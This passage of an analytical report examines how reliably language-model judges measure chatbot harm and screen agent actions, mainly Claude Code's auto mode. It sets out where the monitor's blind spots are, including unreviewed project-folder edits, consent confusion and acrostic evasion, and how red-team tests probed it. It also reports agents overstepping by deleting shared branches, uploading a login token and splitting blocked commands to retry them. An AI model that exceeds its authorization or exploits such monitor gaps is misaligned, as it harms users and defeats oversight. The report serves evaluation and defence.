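If the true rate is 15%, the limit is 25% and the judge's TPR is 90%, the judge helps as long as its FPR is below about 8%. With a true rate of 1.1% and a limit of 2%, the FPR has to be below about 0.56%. The derivation makes the human-only test look slightly better than it is, and calculating directly from the two procedures with 1,000 human labels gives a break-even FPR of about 1.1%. The company's judge has an FPR of 2%, which is too high by either calculation. A chatbot with a true rate of 1.1% would pass the human-only test with 1,000 labels about 70% of the time, but would pass the judge-assisted test a little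 under half the time.

An estimate from human labels becomes more precise as unsafe responses become rarer, because the number of unsafe ones varies less from one sample to the next. The noise from the judge's false alarms stays about the same. So the judge helps least with very safe models, which are the ones a company would most like to certify.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data differently. It doesn't need the TPR or FPR. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them by how much more or less often the judge flags the large set than the labelled one:

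p = h + λ·(q − q′)

Here h is the share of the labelled sample that people marked unsafe, q′ is the share of that sample that the judge flags, and λ is the weight given to the judge. Basic PPI sets λ to 1. PPI++, a refined version, chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. If the judge is useless, λ drops to about 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that basic PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Applying their formulas to the company's numbers gives these standard errors around the estimate of 1.1%:

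| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.54 |
| Basic PPI (λ = 1) | 0.49 |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 0.33 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.30) | 0.28 |

Only PPI++ benefits from the judge's labels here, and the gain is small. Its estimate is about as precise as one from 1,370 human labels alone, so the judge's 10,000 labels help about as much as 370 more human labels would.

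In Feng and colleagues' experiments, too, the PPI methods usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges. They defend their test by pointing out that it shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes. That is useful, but a company can calculate the TPR and FPR from the same labelled sample whichever method it uses. It would probably do best to base the claim on PPI++ and publish the judge's error rates with it.

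No practical method did as well as the Feng test did when given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues tried to close some of that gap by restricting the estimates to a plausible range, such as a TPR above 50%. This gave the test more power, but it may certify too many unsafe models if the judge's real error rates lie outside the range.

### What the certificate covers

A certified rate is an average over the kind of responses in the sample. A chatbot with an average unsafe rate of 1% could respond unsafely to 0.5% of ordinary requests and to half of the requests that use a type of attack making up 1% of traffic. The certificate is no reason to trust any particular response, so a screen that must allow or block single items still needs its own threshold and error rates.

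A low rate of harmful emails among those a screen delivers may mostly reflect how few harmful emails arrived in the first place. A company also can't use the screen itself to judge the delivered emails. The screen has already passed all of them, so with the same prompt and threshold it would flag almost none.

The calculation also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the large set as on the labelled one. Suppose the company measured an FPR of 2% on last year's chatbot, but the FPR on this year's responses is 1%. If the judge flags 3% of them, the company reports an unsafe rate of 1.1%, when the true rate is 2.2%, which is over the limit. Adding more judge labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, and would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

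A judge's error rates change with the model whose answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, the difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this difference, so when the difference is small, it magnifies any mismatch in error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one model's error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two chatbots are equally vulnerable to attack, but a judge with different error rates on each puts their attack success rates at 46% and 60%.

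The same problem can arise with new versions of the same system. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared successive versions of a coding agent on 250 software problems, using tests to check whether each fix worked. Correcting the judges' results with error rates from the older version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges also accepted more of the failed fixes when the agent was more capable. This is a single-author preprint about code. If the same pattern holds for unsafe responses, though, a judge would miss more of them as the chatbot improved, and each release would look safer than it was.

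The company can avoid most of this by drawing a new human-labelled sample for each release, at random from the same responses that the judge labels. It then does not have to assume that old error rates still apply. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the Rogan–Gladen correction and also resamples its human-labelled data when calculating uncertainty, so that its margins of error reflect how few human labels it has. Neither precaution helps if the reviewers mislabel responses, since every method here treats their labels as correct.

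## Claude Code's auto mode, a judge that approves or blocks an agent's actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits software on a developer's computer, runs commands there and can reach other systems, so one bad action can delete a colleague's work or publish a password. Even if bad actions are rare on average, the next command could be one. By default, Claude Code used to ask the developer whether to run it. But users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and tended to stop reading them closely after a while. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a language-model judge decides instead.

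Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents includes one where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. These agents were trying to help but went further than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic tuned the judge to catch this and honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one. A separate detector scans what the agent reads for prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

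### Which actions reach the judge, and what it sees

Many actions never reach the judge. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search. It also allows actions the user has chosen to always allow, though auto mode suspends any of the user's rules that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Claude Code also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder, because such edits are routine and developers can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the judge, including typed commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

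The judge at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long fixed prompt. Its rubric has more than twenty rules for blocking, including rules against irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off security logs. The rubric also has a short list of exceptions and instructions for working out what the user has authorized. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

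The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions from the session so far. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, since they could get the judge to approve something it shouldn't, and the results of earlier actions, since those may contain an attacker's text. The judge therefore lacks some facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

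Anthropic tested the judge with other inputs on its collection of overeager actions. Adding the agent's explanations and the results made the judge worse. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw the actions without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### A fast check and a reasoning check

The judge checks each action in one or two stages. In the first, fast stage, it writes a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it writes no, the action runs. If it writes yes, the same model gets the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning, and then gives the final verdict. Because the two prompts are nearly identical, Claude Code can reuse most of the stored first prompt, so the second call needs less computation.

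Anthropic describes setting the balance between misses and false alarms through the wording of the instruction, and its published account describes no numerical threshold. A program could get finer control by reading the probability of "yes" from the fast check and comparing it with a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would block everything blocked before and some more, whereas a new wording can reverse verdicts in both directions. Changing the wording also gives no direct way to aim for a particular false positive rate, so the team has to try wordings and count the errors.

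Anthropic measured the errors on three labelled sets:

| | Staff's ordinary actions (10,000) | Real overeager actions (52) | Synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | false positives | misses | misses |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Both checks have to flag an action before Claude Code blocks it. The reasoning check can therefore release what the fast check flagged, but it can't catch what the fast check missed. For the two checks together,

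false positive rate = f·k

miss rate = m + (1 − m)·r

Here f and m are the fast check's false positive and miss rates, k is the share of its false alarms that the reasoning check upholds, and r is the share of dangerous actions flagged by the fast check that the reasoning check releases. The published rates give k = 0.4 / 8.5, or about 5%, so the reasoning check removed about 95% of the false alarms. The value of r is (17 − 6.6) / 93.4, or about 11%, for the overeager actions and 4% for the synthetic thefts.

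Suppose 100,000 actions reach the judge and 0.1% of them are dangerous, the same invented base rate as before.

| | Dangerous blocked (of 100) | Harmless blocked (of 99,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Both checks | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The reasoning check lets through about ten more dangerous actions but prevents about 8,100 false alarms, or roughly 780 for each extra miss. It is worth having unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm.

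A single false alarm does little harm here, because Claude Code tells the agent why the judge blocked the action, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. If each retry wasted ten seconds, 780 of them would take about two hours, a much smaller loss than a deleted customer database. On these invented numbers, a team working on such a database might do better with the fast check alone. But that depends on the real base rate of dangerous actions, which Anthropic hasn't published. If one action in 100,000 were dangerous, accepting one more miss would prevent about 78,000 false alarms.

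False alarms also add up within a session. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user, or stops if no user is present. If a session sends 200 harmless actions to the judge, the fast check alone would wrongly block 17 on average, close to the limit of twenty. With both checks, the average is 0.8.

Sending every action straight to the reasoning check would not have removed most of the misses. On the overeager set, the reasoning check released about 10% of the set's actions after the fast check had flagged them, so it would have missed at least that many by itself. It would also have had to reason about every harmless action instead of one in twelve.

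### The labels behind the error rates

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on only 52 actions. It corresponds to 9 misses, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The fast check's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Averaging over several runs could explain the figure, but Anthropic doesn't mention doing this.

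Anthropic also tuned the fast check on the 52 actions and used its overeager test set to decide what the judge should see, so the miss rate would probably be higher on new overeager actions.

The overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample is not random and leaves out actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder for a judge to spot, the true miss rate is even higher. The interval for the synthetic thefts is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated them for the test and they cover only one kind of danger.

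Anthropic doesn't explain in its published account how it knew that the 10,000 ordinary actions were harmless. It may have assumed so because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. That assumption would hardly affect the false positive rate. Both checks together blocked about 40 of the 10,000 actions, and if eight of those were dangerous, the rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.32%. But any dangerous action among the 9,960 or so that were allowed would have been wrongly counted as a correct verdict. Using the employees' own approvals as labels would be little better, because people approve requests so readily.

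It is also unclear whether the 10,000 include actions that skip the judge, such as file searches. If half of them skipped it, the judge would have wrongly blocked 0.8% of the actions it checked. All of this traffic came from Anthropic's staff. By default the judge trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to that folder, so it blocks writes to a company's own cloud storage until someone adds that storage to Anthropic's list of trusted systems. A company that hasn't done this may see many more false alarms.

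In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed set of code changes, and the judge would take that as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

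### Paid testers against the judge

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published a week earlier, presents the evidence for the change. All of that evidence comes from tests and analyses that Anthropic ran or commissioned.

The largest test compared the judge with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The judge then ruled on the same commands.

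| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the judge caught 89%. If the testers had also reviewed the commands the judge allowed, they would have caught only six more, raising the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published the totals for blocked commands and the counts for both kinds of disagreement between tester and judge, and subtraction gives the other counts.

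The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the judge's rate stayed flat. This fits the studies of false alarms that Axelsson drew on, in which operators lost trust in a device that was usually wrong.

But the testers weren't working on their own code. A developer who might lose a month of work has a better reason to read a command than someone paid to complete a session in a test environment, so 13.6% probably understates how well people do when their own work is at risk. Knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers a little more careful, but that is unlikely to have made up for having nothing at stake.

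People's behavior in real use is more ambiguous. Users approve 97% of requests to run something but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they are clearly able to say no. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, and approving those isn't a mistake. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests turned off, and for those users the alternative to the judge is no review at all.

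Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the experiment used. If the vendor repeated a dozen commands many times, the 1,053 verdicts are much weaker evidence about the judge than verdicts on 1,053 different commands would be. Anthropic also reports no false positive rate for either the testers or the judge, and a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate from March suggests this is unlikely, but Anthropic changed the judge between that measurement and this experiment.

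In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Sessions graded by another model

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model scored harm from 0 to 10, where 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, again from 0 to 10. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

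The judge could explain the difference, but so could users' choice of mode, since they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. For example, if each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Readers can't rule this out because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions they came from.

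The grading model is also a judge, with a threshold of 7 on its harm scale. Anthropic reports that the gap appeared at every level of severity, so the choice of 7 didn't cause it. Anthropic doesn't report any comparison between the model's grades and human ones.

### Tests by outside attackers

*Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo reported the weaknesses it found to Anthropic, which changed the judge, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo's account contains no error rates. The published figures all come from Anthropic, which reports that the judge's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

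That average includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic before the changes. Better evidence comes from a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new miss rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic published no false positive rate for the new version, so we don't know whether it raises more false alarms.

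Anthropic also hired another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the number of independent tests is closer to 72, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 4%.

The result also shows very little about the judge, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With all of Claude Code's checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average across three models, or about two of 2,160 attempts.

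### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a very different result. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 everyday server-administration requests, such as cancelling computing jobs, deleting old stored files or branches, and restarting services. The requests varied in how precisely they named their targets, how many targets there were and whether the system was live. For each request, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change and those it had to leave alone, which often had very similar names. An action counted as unsafe if it touched anything outside the permitted list. The agent worked through each request once and took 253 actions that changed something.

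Their published totals and rates are enough to rebuild the counts:

| | Unsafe actions | Blocked | Miss rate | Safe actions | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reviewed them | 91 | 27 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| Judge never saw them | 51 | 0 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **142** | **27** | **81.0%** | **111** | **22** | **19.8%** |

Part of the gap between these results and Anthropic's comes from actions that never reached the judge. The test projects kept their records of jobs, stored files and services in the project folder, so when the agent changed a record, Claude Code treated it as a routine edit. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to evade anything. Anthropic allows such edits because a developer can review them later, but that is much less reassuring when the file controls something that is running now.

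Yet the unreviewed edits account for only 11 of the 81 percentage points. The judge missed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did review. More strikingly, it blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so on this set a block carried no information about whether the user had authorized the action. (The 32% is somewhat inflated, because the agent sometimes split a blocked command into several and tried each one, and every new block counted again.)

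Auto mode blocked more actions on the high-risk systems. It blocked 12% of unsafe actions and 9% of safe ones on the low-risk systems, compared with 25% of unsafe actions and 35% of safe ones on the high-risk systems. It was no better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones when the risk was higher, so this looks like the same judge with a lower threshold for blocking.

The main cause is probably that almost every case in the stress test poses the problem Anthropic had already identified in the judge's misses. The commands planted for the paid testers were dangerous regardless of who had asked for them. In the stress test, whether the agent may delete one branch or the one next to it depends only on what the user meant. The judge sees the user's message and the command, but not the results of the agent's earlier searches, which might show who owns what, so in many of these cases it may have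 lacked the information to answer correctly.

Some of the 22 false alarms may also come from a difference in labelling. Under Anthropic's rules, the judge should block an action when the agent has picked the target itself, as in the "cancel my job" example. Ji and colleagues count the same action as safe if the agent happened to pick the right job, so a judge that followed Anthropic's rules exactly would be marked as raising a false alarm. This difference can't explain the misses, because a stricter reading of consent should have led to more blocks.

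Some of the misses may also come from different definitions of an unsafe action. Anthropic intends the judge to catch actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, whereas the stress test counts any change to an item outside the permitted list, even on a low-risk development system. Some of those changes, though unauthorized, are arguably not dangerous. This explanation is weaker for the high-risk systems, where auto mode still missed 75% of the unsafe actions.

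Ji and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus, to apply their lists to the 253 actions. A person independently labelled 50 of them and disagreed with the model on six. Reversing those six labels lowers the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%, which they present as a sign that the result is robust. But six disagreements in 50 suggest about 30 in the full set. If all 30 were harmless actions that the model had wrongly labelled as misses, the miss rate would still be about 76%, so the conclusion holds under a much harsher check than theirs.

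Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 selected actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic. Only the 0.4% false positive rate comes from ordinary use. Ji and colleagues are right that their own figure of 81% doesn't contradict the 17%. They built a set in which more than half of the actions were unsafe and nearly all were hard to judge, so the 81% doesn't estimate how much auto mode misses in ordinary use. Nobody has measured how well people would judge the same 253 actions. A developer who knows which branches belong to a colleague should easily do better than the judge, but a paid tester clicking through requests might not.

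### Later versions

The March error rates and the April stress test both predate changes that Anthropic has made to the judge. According to the August announcement, the judge now also receives information about whether the destination for code is public, private or trusted, and whether there is unsaved work that a command might discard. This information comes from the system rather than the agent, so the judge gets some of the context it was missing without seeing the agent's arguments. Anthropic has also added rules that the judge should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user requests them.

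None of these changes gives the judge information about which of two similar jobs the user meant. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that some actions still skip the judge. It also states that, from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

*Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode inside Claude Code by getting the agent to propose particular actions. Auto mode allowed every action that the user's own message instructed the agent to take. A judge of consent should do this for most actions, but it means that the measured miss rate depends heavily on how the testers present the request. The agent also refused to propose some of the actions, so auto mode was tested on fewer actions than the other systems in the comparison.

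*Shall We Approve?* (2026) first runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and gives the judge a short report of what changed. In one case, a database command the user had requested also deleted three tables. Auto mode had allowed it, but the judge with the report blocked it, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed. The report barely changed the typical time for a verdict (3.2 seconds, compared with 3.3 without it) and raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The case comes from tasks auto mode had allowed, so it shows what such a report can add, but not how often auto mode makes this kind of mistake.

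## Safety judges tested on text unlike their validation sets

Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another, partly because the two teams had collected different kinds of action. This kind of difference between the items used to validate a judge and the items it later screens is called distribution shift. It tends to make guard models' confidence scores less accurate and can also make their verdicts worse.

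*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, claims that under such shifts safety judges do "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". The data support a narrower claim, mainly because of how the researchers chose which responses people would label.

### Four judges and 6,642 labelled responses

The audit distinguishes three shifts:

- Attack shift comes from the method someone uses to get a harmful response out of a chatbot. Some methods leave the response garbled or oddly phrased, unlike the harmful text in a judge's training data.
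- Model shift occurs when a judge validated on one chatbot's responses has to judge another's.
- Data shift comes from the subject matter. A judge that recognizes explicit violence may overlook subtle propaganda.

The researchers sent 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests, all harmful, to four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B) using five methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. People rated the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Four judges then classified the responses. They were Llama Guard 3, an Aegis guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier.

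To measure accuracy, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and method. That left 2,746 responses, on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses to direct prompting, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Direct prompting sends the request unaltered, so garbled text can't fully explain the low accuracy.

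A badly placed threshold can also produce low accuracy, even if a judge ranks the items well. The researchers therefore measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method. No threshold can make up for a ranking that close to chance. If harmful and harmless responses have the same distribution of scores, any threshold that catches 90% of the harmful ones also blocks 90% of the harmless ones, and lowering the false alarm rate lowers recall by the same amount.

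The table shows the recall that three rankings would allow at a given false positive rate if harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 10% | Recall at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 3% | 22% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 85% | 99% |

Even at an AUROC of 0.64, the best threshold would reach only about 60% accuracy on a balanced set. The published curves mostly stay close to the diagonal, rather than being good at one end and worse than chance at the other, which could also give an AUROC near 0.5. Reversing the verdicts would only raise 0.48 to 0.52.

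### The responses that nobody labelled

The researchers first ran all the responses through another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only those it flagged. They did this because most attempts to get a harmful response fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But this filtering affects nearly every result in the audit.

No one reviewed the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can't show how many there were or whether the other four judges would have caught them.

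The selection also makes judges that resemble StrongREJECT look weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and two judges each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. People label only the 180 responses that the first judge flagged, half of which are harmful. The second judge's apparent accuracy then depends on how many of the first judge's false alarms it repeats.

| Responses used to test the second judge | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Accuracy, both classes weighted equally |
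|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% |
| The 180, if the judges' errors are independent | 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 90% |
| The 180, if it repeats two thirds of the false alarms | 81 of 90 | 60 of 90 | 62% |

So a judge that is right on 90% of all responses can score only slightly above chance on the selected ones. The size of this effect in the audit is unknown, because measuring it would require labels on the responses that StrongREJECT passed.

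Some of the disagreement may also come from the labelling rule. People rated how willing the model was to comply, so instructions that would never work still counted as harmful. A judge that counts only usable instructions as harmful will disagree with those labels even when it applies its own standard correctly.

The audit also covers only four judges, all specialized safety classifiers from 2024. It includes no general-purpose model like the one behind auto mode, so it provides little evidence about a screen built on a current model.

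The selection does not affect StrongREJECT's precision, because precision concerns only flagged responses. Of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT flagged, people rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The paper gives 78%, but by its own counts that is the share not rated harmful. The 22% still depends on the mix of models and methods, since some combinations produced many more flags than others.

The accuracy results still suggest that none of these judges could serve as a second check on StrongREJECT's alarms. A second check can work, as auto mode's reasoning stage shows, but a team has to test it on the first check's actual alarms. High accuracy on a general test set doesn't show that it will correct them.

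The 13-point gap between Llama's and Gemma's responses is also hard to dismiss because the same selection rule applied to both. But StrongREJECT may have made different mistakes on the two models' responses, so the gap may not be due to model shift alone.

### Attack success rates corrected for false alarms

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the chatbot's responses to a request, so more attempts mean more chances for a false alarm to count as a success. In the audit, Best-of-N tried each request up to 10,000 times. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the judge would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 harmless responses, and the attack would almost certainly count as a success.

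*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. Suppose the reported rates are 80% for one attack and 50% for another, but only 25% of the judge's flags are right for the first, compared with 60% for the second. The corrected rates are 20% and 30%, so the ranking reverses. In the paper's audit, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared but the lowest corrected rate.

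The calculation works if the test stops at the first flagged response. If the test collects ten flagged responses to a request, and each independently has a 25% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 94%. The researchers recommend collecting several for this reason. At StrongREJECT's overall precision of 22%, a tester would need 13 independent flags to be 95% sure that at least one response is harmful. But flags on responses to the same request aren't independent, because a judge that wrongly flags one response will probably wrongly flag others like it. Having a person read a few of the flagged responses would be safer.

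The correction still leaves out misses, and it needs a separate precision for each attack and model.

### Newer chatbots and new features

*MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, gives more evidence of model shift. In its tests of five chatbots, Llama Guard's agreement with people ranged from 77% to 93%, depending on which chatbot had written the responses. Two newer guards, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the chatbots, so at least one guard must have been badly wrong there, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

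A new feature in the same product can also cause a shift. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied AI agents that keep a memory of earlier sessions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 855 responses that an agent gave without memory and 855 that it gave to the same requests with memory. A person also labelled both groups.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, according to the person | 83 | 177 |
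| Responses the judge flagged | 114 | 287 |
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |

Recall stayed high while the false positive rate nearly quadrupled, so a team that measured only recall would have missed the change. The judge also exaggerated the danger of memory, finding a rise in unsafe responses of 20 percentage points, compared with 11 in the person's labels. The person agreed with 81 of the 161 cases in which the judge attributed an unsafe response to memory.

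This comparison has two advantages over the March audit. The person labelled responses whether or not the judge had flagged them, and the requests were the same in both conditions. But it covers only one fairly old judge.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 538 risky Chinese requests and 8,877 altered versions to four large models. They collected 37,660 responses, again without using a judge's verdict to select them, and had seven judges classify them. On the altered requests, no judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate. Acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message, lowered the recall of all seven.

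Models wrote most of the reference labels in that study, and three experts audited samples of them without seeing the models' labels. Model-written labels can overstate the accuracy of a judge that makes the same mistakes as those models, whereas StrongREJECT's selection in the March audit could make a similar judge look worse. Yang and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence that judges' strengths differ than of exactly how often each one errs.

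### An apology in front of a harmful answer

Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a request, so apologies and safe responses tend to occur together. A judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. If 80% of the safe responses in a labelled set begin with an apology, high accuracy on that set doesn't show whether the judge detects harm or only apologies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to risky prompts. They first asked the judges to compare the safety of each response with that of a copy that had an apology added in front. The right answer was a tie, because the rest of the text was the same, including any harmful content. They then had the judges compare different chatbots' responses, added the apology to all of one chatbot's responses, and measured how much its win rate changed.

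| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a chatbot's win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 |
| Command R | −49% | −8 |

The paper's best-known figure, a preference of up to 98%, comes from the first test. An apology can decide nearly every comparison when nothing else separates the two responses. When the responses really differed, the effect was at most 15 points, which is still enough to change which of two similar chatbots looks safer.

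The other changes in wording mattered less. An invented citation lowered a chatbot's win rate by up to 8 points, while a longer paraphrase or a friendly closing offer of help hardly changed it. Larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones in most of the model families, but they weren't consistently less affected by the wording.

All 11 judges are now old, and they compared pairs of responses rather than deciding whether to block a single one. A team can run the same kind of test on its own screen without new labels, because adding an apology to a harmful response leaves it harmful. Any verdict that changes from "block" to "allow" is therefore an error. Tests with accidental features of style don't measure how well a screen would resist text written deliberately to mislead it.

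### When several judges vote

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found little benefit in combining judges so that the others might outvote one judge's mistake. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with people's ratings, and on several of the 100 requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

The explanation is that judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting wasn't a dependable way to improve accuracy, and it gives a model of the problem. Each item has its own chance of being judged correctly, which varies around the judges' average accuracy p. If ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, then with

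s = 1/ρ − 1, α = p·s and β = (1 − p)·s

the chance that at least two of three judges are right is

[α(α + 1)(α + 2) + 3α(α + 1)β] / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)]

For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 12% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.5, two extra judges add less than two points of accuracy, and one in nine unanimous verdicts is wrong. If the judges are right less than half the time, voting can lower accuracy.

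JudgeStressTest, the harder of the audit's two new test sets, gives direct evidence that the judges share errors. It contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. The researchers also checked each judge on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. If errors were independent, a judge would be about as accurate on those responses as on any others, but one judge's accuracy was only 17%.

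The easier set, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy on these was 70%, up from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the researchers chose the requests by how accurately the judges scored them. The set may make comparisons between attacks less noisy, but it can't validate a screen that must handle the subjects on which judges are least accurate, because it leaves those subjects out.

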